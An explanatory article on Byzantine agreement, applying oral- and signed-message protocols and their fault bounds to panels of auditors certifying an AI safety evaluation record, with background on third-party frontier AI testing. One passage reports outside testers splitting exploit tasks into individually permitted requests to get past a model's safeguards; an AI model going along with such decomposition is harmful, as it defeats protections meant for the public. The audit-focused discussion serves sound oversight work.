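# Byzantine agreement among independent auditors certifying one AI safety evaluation record, and what signed gossip can expose

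## The audit panel, its shared record and the ways an auditor can fail

Byzantine agreement is a problem in distributed computing, the study of computers that work together by exchanging messages. A group has to settle on one value even though some members may stop working, lose messages or lie, and the reliable members do not know in advance which ones are unreliable. The name comes from a story about Byzantine generals who must agree by messenger on a plan of attack while traitors among them send false messages. The problem came up early on in aircraft computers and is now also found in blockchains.

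A similar problem arises when several organisations audit one AI model. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new model can break into a company network without human help. A single auditor might be careless or depend on the developer's goodwill, so the regulator uses a panel of n auditors. Each auditor tests the model, and together they publish one record stating which model they tested, how, and with what results. The regulators, customers and journalists who read the record cannot repeat the tests. If an auditor gives one result to its colleagues and another to the press, or if two versions of the record circulate, these readers cannot tell which to believe. The theory gives exact answers on how large n must be for the honest auditors to end up with the same record when up to f panel members are faulty.

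### Outside testing in late 2026

Independent testing of frontier models, the most capable of the day, is a young practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Little of today's testing meets that definition. Developers that give outside testers access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can influence the testing's timing, scope and publication.

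Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information and examine risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about something material only at AAL-4.

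A recent case shows the usual arrangement. METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, assessed Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement, with some information from Anthropic and with API access, which lets an outsider query a model that stays on the developer's machines. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Anthropic printed that text in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and METR also put it on its own website. The second copy matters because a reader who has only the system card depends on the developer to pass on the auditor's words unchanged.

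System cards also give an idea of how often two outsiders examine the same claim. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model released with stricter and looser safeguards, Anthropic says it ran most evaluations in-house. It reports findings from one outside tester, METR, on the model's ability to automate AI research. METR had API access for ten business days but worked mainly from background knowledge and what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic also cites METR on this question in the June card for the preceding model. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic says only that external testing was consistent with its own conclusion.

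The cybersecurity testing came closer to a panel. Three outside organisations attacked the safeguards of Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours on tasks that each required an exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability, 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts, and Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on tasks it had created. None of them got a working exploit out of Fable 5.1 alone. But they did different work and reported separately, and Anthropic wrote the combined account. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and judged that one was permitted patching, and that in the other ten the testers had split the task into requests that its policy also allows. That judgement may well be right, but auditors on a panel would have to settle it among themselves before they published anything.

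These cards all come from one developer, and practice varies. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, notes that member firms want different things from outside testers. Some engagements confirm the developer's work, for example by repeating its tests, while others apply the assessor's own methods or supply expertise that the developer lacks. A panel that certifies one claim needs something close to repetition, because auditors using four different methods would have four different results to report. The Forum also observes that few organisations can do such work, which limits the size of a panel. Government institutes have run some joint tests, but second opinions on ordinary benchmark results are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and found that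 only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

Recent American law does little to change this. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, Illinois enacted a law in 2026 that requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. California created a register of AI auditors and a process for setting audit standards, and Virginia ordered a study of how to license auditors. The article describes no requirement for several auditors to examine the same claim. The Massachusetts Senate voted in July to require outside evaluators to check the strongest models for catastrophic dangers, but the requirement is part of a larger bill that both chambers must agree on by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

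The federal government has voluntary pledges instead. In early December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House that each would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post). One auditor per company would satisfy the pledge, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. None of these measures requires a panel of auditors for a single claim, so a developer, a regulator or the auditors themselves would have to choose to set one up.

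The standard tools also lack cryptographic signatures, on which much of the theory depends. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the evaluation services of Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Google, using documentation from May 2026, and found that none of the three signs its results. OpenAI had scheduled its service to close on 30 November. Ansari classes cryptographic proof of an evaluation result as a research matter, a label that means roughly five to ten years. A panel can start with the much simpler step of having each auditor sign its own statement, and software for that has existed for decades.

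### What the record contains

A record must be specific enough to show whether the auditors agree on it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guidance note from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and its settings, the uncertainty of the results and any conflicts of interest. A panel needs a few more entries so that outsiders can compare statements. The right-hand column below shows an invented record.

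| Field | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | The exact version under test | Model M, snapshot of 1 November |
| Test version | Which tasks and which scoring rules | Intrusion Test 3.2, 103 tasks |
| Settings | Safeguards, prompts, tools, number of attempts | Safeguards off, one attempt per task |
| Results | Score, uncertainty and verdict | 83 of 100 solved, 95% interval 74–89%; threshold 60%; crosses |
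| Exclusions | What the auditors dropped or withheld, and why | 3 tasks dropped after a server fault; task texts withheld |
| Interests | Who paid, who gave access, who could edit | Regulator paid; developer gave access and checked facts |
| Sequence number | Which issue of the record this is | No. 1 |

Recording which model was tested is harder than it looks. Reuel and colleagues point out that one model may appear in different sources as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". METR calls the snapshot it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in one publication and "Model 3 Early" in another. Even a correct name may not establish which model answered the questions. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, independent testers of Claude Fable 5 found that it refused some prompts or routed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Two auditors who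 tested "Fable 5" in good faith could therefore have measured different mixtures of the two models, and a record without settings and exclusions would not show why their results differed. Such gaps are normal at present, since Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the entries in their collection lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result.

The exclusions cover what the auditors withhold as well as what went wrong. ISED advises evaluators to withhold dangerous material, jailbreak methods and test questions that might leak into the training data of later models. A panel can withhold a file and still identify it by publishing its hash, a short string of characters, often 64, that a standard program computes from the file. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can in practice construct a second file that shares it. The four auditors might print the hash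 of their secret task set in the record, so that a regulator who later receives the set can check that it is the one they named. If the secret is short enough to guess, such as a verdict of yes or no, an auditor must add random characters before hashing it, or an outsider could hash both possibilities and compare the results with the published hash.

The sequence number guards against false accusations. An auditor who corrects a mistake has made two incompatible statements, both in good faith. If the correction carries the number 2, readers can see that it replaces number 1. Two different statements numbered 1 can't be explained this way, because neither is marked as replacing the other.

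### Four auditors, at most one of them faulty

Auditors A, B, C and D each test whether model M crosses the danger threshold and report 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The panel has n = 4 auditors and assumes before it starts that at most f = 1 of them is faulty. The honest auditors do not know whether there is a faulty one or who it is. An honest auditor follows the agreed procedure and reports what it measured. Near the threshold, two honest auditors may well measure different things without either being faulty.

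Suppose the four auditors have agreed that the record will state "crosses" if at least three of the four reports are 1, and "does not cross" otherwise. A and B have measured 1, C has measured 0, and D is faulty. D reports 1 to A and 0 to B and C.

| List held by | A's report | B's report | C's report | D's report | Total | Record it would publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Crosses |
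| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Does not cross |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Does not cross |

All three honest auditors have applied the rule correctly, yet they are about to publish contradictory records. They could compare what D told each of them, but D can join that exchange too and lie about what it said or what it heard from the others.

D's behaviour is called equivocation, which means making conflicting statements to different parties about the same matter. There are milder ways to fail. In a crash fault, an auditor works correctly up to some moment and then stops for good, as when D goes bankrupt after sending its result to A but before sending it to anyone else. In an omission fault, an auditor keeps working but fails to send or receive some messages, although everything it does send is correct, as when D reports to A and B but fails to send its message to C. A Byzantine fault is any behaviour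 at all, including taking a bribe from the developer and telling each colleague whatever will do the most damage. Crashes and omissions are special cases of Byzantine faults, so a procedure that withstands one Byzantine auditor also withstands one that only crashes or omits messages. The definition makes no distinction between a hacked auditor and a corrupt one, because colleagues see only the messages and not the motive.

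An auditor can also lie without equivocating. If D measured 1 and reports 0 to everybody, all its statements match, so comparing messages will not reveal the lie.

Digital signatures can help expose equivocation. An auditor publishes a public key and uses the matching private key, which it keeps secret, to sign a particular statement. Anyone who has the public key can check that the key's holder signed exactly those words. If A signs "record 1: crosses" and B forwards the message to C, C can confirm that it came from A without trusting B. The signature is not evidence that A ran the test properly, or at all.

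### What the panel has to achieve

The honest auditors in the example need what computer scientists call interactive consistency, which means that all honest auditors finish with an identical list of n values, in which each honest auditor's entry is the value it actually reported. Of the four auditors, A, B and C must all finish with (1, 1, 0, x). D is faulty, so there may be no correct value for x. It can be 0, 1 or "no report", as long as A, B and C all have the same one. Applying the same rule to their identical lists then gives each of them the same record.

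D keeps its vote under this arrangement. The record reads "crosses" if x = 1 and "does not cross" if x = 0, so D can still tip a divided panel. But D can no longer make A and B publish different results.

When the panel wants a single verdict rather than the full list, it has to meet three conditions. Agreement means that no two honest auditors reach different verdicts, so A may not publish "crosses" while B publishes "does not cross". Validity, in its usual form, means that if all honest auditors reported the same value, the verdict must be that value. If A, B and C all measured 1, for example, D could not change the verdict to "does not cross". The three-out-of-four rule guarantees this when it is applied to identical lists. Termination means that every honest auditor eventually reaches a verdict, so A, B and C still publish even if D never sends a message.

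Each condition is easy to meet if the panel gives up one of the others. Four auditors who always publish "does not cross", whatever they measured, agree and finish at once, but their record is worthless because it lacks validity. If each auditor publishes its own result, the panel gives up agreement. If the panel waits until all four members have confirmed every entry, it will never contradict itself, but a single silent auditor can stop it from ever publishing. The December pledges to the White House set a date for hiring auditors but none for results, so even an auditor working alone might never publish.

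Agreement here means that the honest auditors hold the same record, but that record may still be false. Suppose the developer gives all four auditors a weaker snapshot than the one it later sells. Every auditor then honestly reports that the model stays below the threshold. The lists match and the signatures are valid, but the record is wrong about the product that customers use. A bug in a scoring program that all four share would also make the agreed record false. The theory covers only faults among the auditors, and the developer is not one of them. Protecting against a deceptive developer requires the kind of access that Brundage and colleagues reserve for AAL-4, which adding auditors who all query the same API does not provide.

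## Agreement without signatures: why three auditors cannot tolerate one liar and four can

With one more round of messages, the four auditors in the example above could have reached identical lists despite D's double report, but no number of rounds would guarantee this for three auditors with one liar among them. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, proved that a group of n ≥ 3 members, up to f of them faulty, can reach interactive consistency if and only if n ≥ 3f + 1, so more than two thirds of the panel must be honest. Before this result, engineers generally assumed that three computers could tolerate a fault in one of them. The designers of SIFT, an aircraft-control computer, at first expected simple majority votes to be enough.

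The theorem rests on four assumptions about messages:

- Auditors talk in pairs, so only A hears what D tells A.
- Every message that an honest auditor sends arrives unaltered.
- The recipient always knows who sent a message.
- The recipient can tell when an expected message has not come, which takes a deadline and clocks that roughly agree.

The auditors here exchange unsigned messages. A can tell B what D said but cannot prove it, so a faulty auditor can misquote its colleagues. Lamport, Shostak and Pease call such messages oral in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). The other assumptions favour the honest auditors, whose messages never go missing or arrive late, so lying alone explains why three auditors cannot tolerate one faulty member.

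Lamport and colleagues simplify the task by looking at one entry of the list at a time. One auditor, the reporter, sends its result to the others, the receivers. All honest receivers must record the same value, and if the reporter is honest, that value must be the one it sent. A panel must be able to do this for one reporter to build the whole list, and if it can, it only has to repeat the procedure for each of the others.

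### Three auditors, one of them faulty

The reporter, C, sends its result to the receivers, A and B, who then tell each other what they heard. The table shows three situations, each with a different faulty auditor.

| Faulty auditor | C tells A | C tells B | B's account of C's report, to A | A's account of C's report, to B | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A records 1 |
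| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | B records 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A and B record the same value |

Suppose A receives a 1 from C and a claim from B that C said 0. A can tell that B or C is lying, but not which. If B is the liar, C is honest and A must record 1. Since A cannot rule this out, it must record 1 whenever it receives these two messages. By the same reasoning, B must record 0 when it receives a 0 from C and a claim from A that C said 1. If C is faulty and sends 1 to A and 0 to B, the two honest auditors therefore end up with different lists.

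Writing "unclear" would not help A, because B could then remove an honest C's report from A's list by lying about it. A weaker goal, called crusader agreement, lets an honest participant leave the entry open if the reporter is faulty, as long as no two honest participants record different values. Decentralized Thoughts' *Crusader Agreement with ≤ 1/3 Error is Impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2021) shows that the same limit applies to this goal.

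The table covers only one exchange of accounts, so it doesn't show whether A and B could catch the liar by asking more questions. Lamport and colleagues tell readers to be very suspicious of such informal arguments, having seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. A proof has to rule out every procedure, with any number of rounds. Pease and colleagues gave one, and Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986) found a shorter one in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*. *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #3* (Roughgarden, 2021) presents the shorter proof as a thought experiment with six machines, which translates easily to auditors.

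Suppose that somebody has written instructions for A, B and C that work whichever one of them is faulty. Make two copies of each auditor's instructions, give them to six clerks, and seat the clerks in a ring:

C1 – A1 – B0 – C0 – A0 – B1 – (back to C1)

C1 has the result 1 to report, and C0 has the result 0. Each clerk talks only to its two neighbours. Every A sits between a B and a C, every B between an A and a C, and every C between an A and a B, so each clerk can follow its instructions as if it sat on an ordinary panel of three. The instructions are not guaranteed to work in a ring of six, but any two neighbours are in exactly the position of two honest auditors whose faulty third colleague simulates the other four clerks.

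C1 and A1 cannot tell their situation from that of an honest C and A on a panel with a faulty B. Since C1 reported 1, A1 must record 1. Similarly, B0 and C0 cannot tell theirs from that of an honest B and C with a faulty A, and since C0 reported 0, B0 must record 0. But A1 and B0 are also adjacent, and they cannot tell their situation from that of an honest A and B with a faulty C, so they must record the same value. This contradicts the first two results, so the instructions cannot exist.

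The proof also shows how a faulty C can attack the panel without any special insight into its procedure. C privately runs four copies of the procedure and sends A the messages from one copy and B the messages from another, so the two honest auditors contradict each other. Roughgarden points out that this attack fails if the auditors sign their messages, because C would have to forge A's and B's signatures in its simulation.

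Randomised procedures don't solve the problem for three auditors either. In *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements*, Graham and Yao (1989) worked out the best chance of success that any such procedure can guarantee with three participants and one fault. It is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 62%, if the faulty participant can read the others' messages in each round before sending its own, and two thirds if all must send at the same moment. In the procedure that reaches 62%, C sends its result to A and B, and A deliberately replaces what it heard with the opposite value 38% of the time. The panel therefore gets the wrong answer 38% of the time even when all three are honest, which is too often for a safety record.

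### Larger panels with too few honest auditors

Six auditors cannot withstand two liars, just as three cannot withstand one, even though the honest members of the larger group have more colleagues to consult. Lamport and colleagues prove this with a simulation argument. Suppose a procedure for six auditors did withstand two faulty ones. Three organisations could then run it, each playing two of the six parts. The organisation with a result to report would play the reporter and one receiver, and the other two would play two receivers each. Messages between two parts played by the same organisation would stay inside that organisation.

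If one organisation is faulty, it corrupts at most two of the six parts, which the procedure tolerates. All the honestly played receivers therefore end with the same value, and each honest organisation copies that value from its own parts. The three organisations would then agree despite one liar, which the ring of clerks showed to be impossible, so the six-auditor procedure cannot exist.

The same argument applies to every panel of three to 3f members, because such a panel can always be split into three groups of one to f members each. For example, five auditors with f = 2 can be split into groups of two, two and one.

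Relaxing validity does not lower the limit. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Distributed Algorithms* (2009) proves that agreement needs n > 3f even if unanimous results must settle the verdict only when no auditor is faulty.

### Four auditors, message by message

A fourth auditor lets the receivers outvote one liar. Lamport and colleagues call their procedure OM(1), for oral messages with one fault. The reporter sends its result to the three receivers, and each receiver passes on what it heard to the other two. Each receiver then records the majority of the three values it holds, or "no report" if no value has a majority.

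Suppose first that the reporter, D, lies. As before, D sends 1 to A and 0 to B and C. A then tells B and C that D sent 1. B tells A and C that D sent 0, and C tells A and B the same. That makes three direct messages and six relayed ones.

Now let A be the reporter, with an honest result of 1, while D lies as a relayer. A sends 1 to B, C and D. B tells C and D that A said 1, and C tells B and D the same. D tells both B and C that A said 0. Again there are nine messages. The honest receivers end up with these values:

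| Run | Receiver | From the reporter | From the other receivers | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D reports and lies | A | 1 | 0 from B, 0 from C | 0 |
| D reports and lies | B | 0 | 1 from A, 0 from C | 0 |
| D reports and lies | C | 0 | 1 from A, 0 from B | 0 |
| A reports 1, D misquotes A | B | 1 | 1 from C, 0 from D | 1 |
| A reports 1, D misquotes A | C | 1 | 1 from B, 0 from D | 1 |

When D is the lying reporter, the three receivers are honest and pass on what they heard, so they all hold the same three values and reach the same result. If D sends a score of 81 to A, 83 to B and 85 to C, no score has a majority and all three record "no report". When the reporter is honest, each honest receiver gets the true score twice, once from the reporter and once from the other honest receiver, which is a majority even if D lies.

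The panel runs OM(1) four times, once for each reporter. A, B and C all finish with the list (1, 1, 0, 0), which contains two 1s, so all three publish "does not cross". Without the relays, A would have published "crosses".

The procedure settles the entry without exposing the liar to everyone. A heard 1 from D, while B and C both say that D told them 0. If at most one auditor is faulty, B and C cannot both be lying, so A can conclude that D is the culprit. B heard 0 from D and was told by A that D said 1, so it cannot tell whether D lied or A misquoted D, and A has no evidence to show it.

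Agreement is guaranteed only if no more than f auditors are faulty. Suppose that C and D are both faulty on this panel of four. D reports 1 to A and 0 to B, and C supports both lies by telling A that D said 1 and B that D said 0. A now holds two 1s and a 0 from B, while B holds two 0s and a 1 from A. They record opposite values, and each sees only one dissenting report, which a single liar could have produced. Dolev, Fischer and colleagues (1982) warn in *An Efficient Algorithm for Byzantine Agreement without Authentication* that agreement can fail without alerting any honest participant whenever there are more faults than planned for.

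### Two faulty auditors

With f = 2, the panel needs seven members, and relaying once is no longer enough. If auditors F and G of a panel A to G are faulty, G can report 1 to A, B and C and 0 to D and E. After the honest auditors exchange what they heard, each holds three 1s and two 0s. F then tells A that it heard 1 from G, which gives A four 1s out of six values, but tells B that it heard 0, which gives B three of each. A therefore records 1, while B has no majority and records "no report".

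The remedy is to treat F's claim about what it heard as a separate report. A to E run OM(1) on that claim to agree on what F says it heard, with F as the reporter and G left out. The auditors do the same for every other relayed value. Each honest auditor then takes the majority of the same six values.

The general procedure, OM(f), repeats this step. In OM(0), the receivers believe the reporter. In OM(f), the reporter sends its value, each receiver uses OM(f − 1) to pass that value on to the other receivers, and each receiver then takes the majority.

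This works for a panel of 3f + 1 auditors whether or not the reporter is honest. If the reporter is faulty, the 3f auditors who relay its value include at most f − 1 liars. Since 3f is more than 3(f − 1), the smaller procedure has enough honest participants to give them all the same relayed values. If the reporter is honest, up to f of the receivers may lie, but even the smallest relay groups have 2f + 1 receivers, so the honest ones form a majority and settle on the true value.

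A message in OM(f) may pass through f relayers after it leaves the reporter, so the procedure takes f + 1 rounds. Dolev and colleagues credit Fischer and Lynch with the first proof that no procedure can always finish in fewer rounds. The limit applies even if faulty auditors only crash and never lie, as MIT OpenCourseWare shows with a chain of small changes.

Four auditors cannot guarantee a valid, unanimous verdict after a single round if one of them may crash. Suppose all four have measured 0 and nobody is faulty, so validity requires the verdict 0. If we delete the message from A to B, as if A had crashed before sending it, C sees no difference and still decides 0, so the other honest auditors must too. We then delete A's remaining messages one by one in the same way. Once A sends nothing, we change its result from 0 to 1, which nobody else can notice, and restore its messages one by one.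 Each change is invisible to some honest auditor, so the verdict stays at 0. After we repeat these steps for B, C and D, all four auditors are honest and have measured 1 but still decide 0, which violates validity.

### How many messages it takes

For four auditors, each report needs 3 direct messages and 3 × 2 = 6 relayed ones, so the panel sends 9 per report and 36 for all four. For seven auditors and f = 2, each report needs 6 + 6 × 5 + 6 × 5 × 4 = 156 messages, and all seven reports need 1,092. The table uses the largest f that each panel can tolerate.

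| Auditors (n) | Tolerable liars (f) | Rounds | Messages per report | Messages for all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 80 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 25 | 150 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 156 | 1,092 |

A fifth or sixth auditor adds work without increasing the number of liars the panel can tolerate. A panel of seven can choose to guard against only one liar, which reduces the total to 252 messages in two rounds.

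The auditors can reduce the larger totals by bundling their messages, as Lamport and colleagues suggest, so that each auditor sends each colleague one email per round. Four auditors then send 12 emails in each of two rounds, or 24 in all, and seven auditors send 42 in each of three rounds, or 126. With seven auditors, the last round is still tedious to do by hand because each email contains 20 statements of the form "B told me that D reported 1 to it", but a short program can do the counting.

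Dolev and colleagues found a procedure whose traffic grows much more slowly with the size of the group, but it takes 2f + 3 rounds. With two faulty auditors, that means seven rounds instead of three. Each auditor on a panel of seven may need a day to answer, so the panel would probably prefer three rounds with longer emails.

All these counts assume that every auditor can reach every other directly. If some cannot, the network must also stay connected after the removal of any 2f members, as the MIT course proves. Four auditors in a ring who speak only to their neighbours cannot tolerate one liar, because removing two opposite members cuts the other two off from each other. A panel of four therefore needs all six direct links. Passing every message through a coordinator is even worse, since a dishonest coordinator could give each auditor a different account of what all the others said.

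### Agreeing only roughly

A panel may not care whether its members record a test score of 82% or 84%. It could ask only that honest auditors end up within 5 percentage points of one another and of what an honest reporter sent. Without signatures, this looser goal still requires n ≥ 3f + 1. Lamport and colleagues prove this by showing that three participants who could agree roughly could also agree exactly. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, study a related problem in which every participant starts with its own real number.

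"The Byzantine Generals Problem" makes the argument with generals who must attack within ten minutes of one another, but it also works with scores. Suppose that A, B and C have a procedure for rough agreement that withstands one liar. C can use it to send A and B a yes-or-no verdict by reporting a score of 80 for "crosses" or 20 for "does not cross". Each receiver records "crosses" if its final score is 75 or more, and "does not cross" if it is 25 or less. A receiver with a score in between asks the other receiver and copies its decision. If neither has decided, both record "does not cross".

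If C is honest, every honest receiver ends within 5 points of 80 or 20 and decides correctly without asking. If C is faulty, A and B are both honest and their scores lie within 5 points of each other, so one cannot have 75 or more while the other has 25 or less. They therefore never decide in opposite directions, and a receiver that has to ask gets a truthful answer. The rough procedure would let three auditors agree on an exact verdict despite a liar, which is impossible, so it cannot exist either. The simulation by three organisations extends this result to all larger panels up to 3f.

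Allowing a wider margin does not help unless the margin is absurdly large. If the two signals are 100 and 0, the same impossibility argument works for any margin below a third of the scale. At a margin of 50 points the task becomes trivial, because every auditor can record 50 without listening to anyone.

### When auditors are in this position

The limit applies whenever an auditor cannot prove to a colleague what a third auditor told it. Phone calls and confidential one-to-one meetings provide no such proof. Unsigned drafts don't either, because if A forwards a file with D's results, B cannot tell whether A changed a number. The unsigned scores from the commercial evaluation services that Ansari examined have the same weakness. A panel that negotiates by phone and signs only the final text is using oral messages until it signs, so the signatures cannot help it agree on what the text should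 contain.

If D announces its result at a meeting of the whole panel, it cannot give A, B and C different numbers, and the assumption that auditors talk only in pairs no longer holds. But D can still be vague. Lamport and colleagues describe the same problem in hardware, where a faulty device sends a borderline signal over a shared wire and some processors read it as 0 and others as 1. An auditor who says that the model "largely" stays below the threshold could have a similar effect. The chair can prevent this by reading a plain 1 or 0 back to the room before anyone leaves. Anyone who missed the meeting still has to rely on what the others say about it.

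A signed report avoids the problem, since B can forward it to A as proof of what D said. Pease and colleagues showed that a group of any size can reach interactive consistency with any number of faulty members, even if those members lie about their own results and withhold what others told them, as long as they cannot alter what they pass on.

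## What digital signatures change, and how many signatures a reader needs

If the auditors sign their reports, three of them can tolerate one liar. Lamport and colleagues show this by adding one assumption to those they make for oral messages: nobody can forge an honest auditor's signature or alter what it has signed without detection, and anyone can verify a signature. The assumption does not cover faulty auditors' signatures, since these auditors may share their private keys and sign in one another's names. Honest auditors' messages must still arrive on time.

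### Three auditors with signed reports

The procedure for one liar is called SM(1), for signed messages with one fault. The reporter, C, signs its result and sends it to A and B, who each forward the signed report to the other. After this exchange, a receiver that has exactly one value signed by C records that value, and a receiver that has two values or none records "no report".

| Faulty auditor | C signs for A | C signs for B | Values with C's signature after forwarding | Result |
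|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0 | A and B both hold 1 and 0 | A and B record "no report" |
| B | 1 | 1 | A holds only 1 | A records 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | B holds only 0 | B records 0 |

These are the same three situations in which the auditors failed with unsigned messages. With signatures, B cannot misquote C, because it would need C's signature on a 0. If C signs both values, A and B see the same two statements and know that C is the liar. Once each auditor has had a turn as reporter, A and B hold identical lists. If both measured 1, both lists are (1, 1, no report).

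The receivers have to be strict about late messages. Suppose C stays silent at first and gives A a signed 1 just before the exchange closes. A has no time to forward it, so A would record 1 and B would record "no report". Under the rule in Decentralized Thoughts (2019), an auditor accepts a report in the second round only if somebody besides the reporter has also signed it. C's late report has one signature, so A rejects it. If B had signed it too, A would accept it, and B would already have the report.

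Lamport and colleagues give the deadlines. An auditor waits until T + k(μ + τ) for a report with k signatures, where T is the time the exchange starts, μ is the longest a message takes to write and deliver, and τ is the most that honest auditors' clocks can differ. Suppose the auditors start at 9:00 on Monday, allow 24 hours per message and keep their clocks within an hour of one another. The deadline is then 10:00 on Tuesday for a report with one signature and 11:00 on Wednesday for a report with two.

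### Any number of liars

The general procedure, SM(f), has f + 1 rounds:

1. In round 1, the reporter signs its result and sends it to everybody.
2. In round k, an auditor accepts a value only if k different auditors have signed it, starting with the reporter.
3. An auditor that accepts a value for the first time adds its own signature and, in the next round, sends the value to everybody who has not yet signed it.
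4. After round f + 1, an auditor that has accepted exactly one value records it. Otherwise it records "no report".

Two faulty auditors, C and D, were enough to break the unsigned procedure in a panel of four. With signatures, suppose D reports a signed 1 to A and B and secretly gives C a signed 0. If C adds its signature and sends the 0 to A in round 2, A accepts it, signs it and forwards it to B, which accepts it in round 3 with three signatures. The honest auditors, A and B, now each hold both 1 and 0, so both record "no report". If C waits until round 3, the 0 still has only two signatures and A rejects it, so A and B both record 1. If the panel had planned only two rounds, C could have sent the 0 to A at the end of round 2, too late for A to tell B.

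The proof for larger panels is similar. An honest reporter signs only one value and sends it to everybody, and nobody can forge another, so all honest auditors record that value. When the reporter is faulty, an honest auditor, A, may accept a value before the last round or in it. If A accepts it before the last round, A forwards it and every other honest auditor has it one round later. If A accepts it in the last round, it carries f + 1 signatures. At most f of them belong to faulty auditors, so an honest auditor signed the value in an earlier round and sent it to everybody else. Either way, all honest auditors end up with the same set of values, so they reach the same decision by applying the same rule.

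This argument does not depend on the ratio of honest auditors to liars, so it holds for a panel of any size. Lamport and colleagues call the problem vacuous for panels of fewer than f + 2 members, because f faults would leave at most one honest auditor, so no two honest auditors could disagree.

Signing also reduces traffic, because an auditor forwards each value only once, when it first accepts it. On a panel of seven with f = 2, an honest report takes 6 direct messages and 30 forwarded ones, compared with 156 messages when nobody signs. A lying reporter could still flood the panel by signing hundreds of different scores. Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, prevent this by having each auditor forward only the first two values it accepts, which are enough to show that the reporter is faulty.

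Signatures also reduce the number of direct links the panel needs. Four auditors in a ring who speak only to their neighbours can tolerate one liar if they sign their messages, but not if they don't. Lamport and colleagues prove that it is enough for the honest auditors to remain connected through one another. The exchange may take longer, and in the ring of four it takes three rounds instead of two. Passing everything through a coordinator is still risky, because a dishonest coordinator can withhold messages even if it cannot alter them.

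### Why signatures do not save rounds

Signatures show who said what, but they don't lower the minimum number of rounds. Fischer and Lynch had established a minimum of f + 1 rounds for unsigned messages. Dolev and Strong proved that this minimum still applies whatever the auditors write in their messages, as long as the panel has more than f + 1 members.

Their proof extends the chain of small changes that ruled out a one-round verdict for four auditors. The argument still holds with signatures because the faulty auditors only have to withhold messages, not forge them. Hiding the changes takes up to one faulty auditor per round, so f faulty auditors can hide them for f rounds but not for f + 1.

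Procedures that use random choices can finish sooner on average, but only in large groups. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* presents one for n = 2f + 1 that takes ten rounds on average, whatever the group's size, if the adversary must choose in advance which members to corrupt. For a panel of seven with f = 3, SM(3) takes only four rounds, so the panel has no reason to use the random version.

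### Where the figure 2f + 1 comes from

In a later note on the 1980 paper by Pease and colleagues, Lamport writes that 2f + 1 processors are enough to tolerate f faulty ones if they use digital signatures. The paper itself proves that signed messages work for any number of processors. The figures differ because they apply to different tasks. A group of any size is enough if the honest auditors only have to copy one another's reports into identical lists, but it needs at least 2f + 1 members if they must also turn the list into a verdict that f liars cannot overturn.

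Suppose two of four auditors are faulty. A and B honestly report 1, while C and D have also measured 1 but report 0 to everybody. All four hold the list (1, 1, 0, 0), and every signature is genuine. Validity requires the verdict 1. But the list would look the same if C and D were honest and A and B were lying, and validity would then require 0, so no voting rule can get both cases right.

No procedure, however elaborate, can guarantee agreement when n is at most 2f. In that case, we can split the panel into two groups of at most f members each. Suppose everyone in the first group starts with 1, everyone in the second starts with 0, and all of them follow the procedure correctly. The first group must decide 1, because it cannot rule out that the second group consists of liars. For the same reason, the second group must decide 0, so the panel disagrees even though everyone is honest. Signatures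 don't prevent this, because in each imagined case the liars sign with their own keys.

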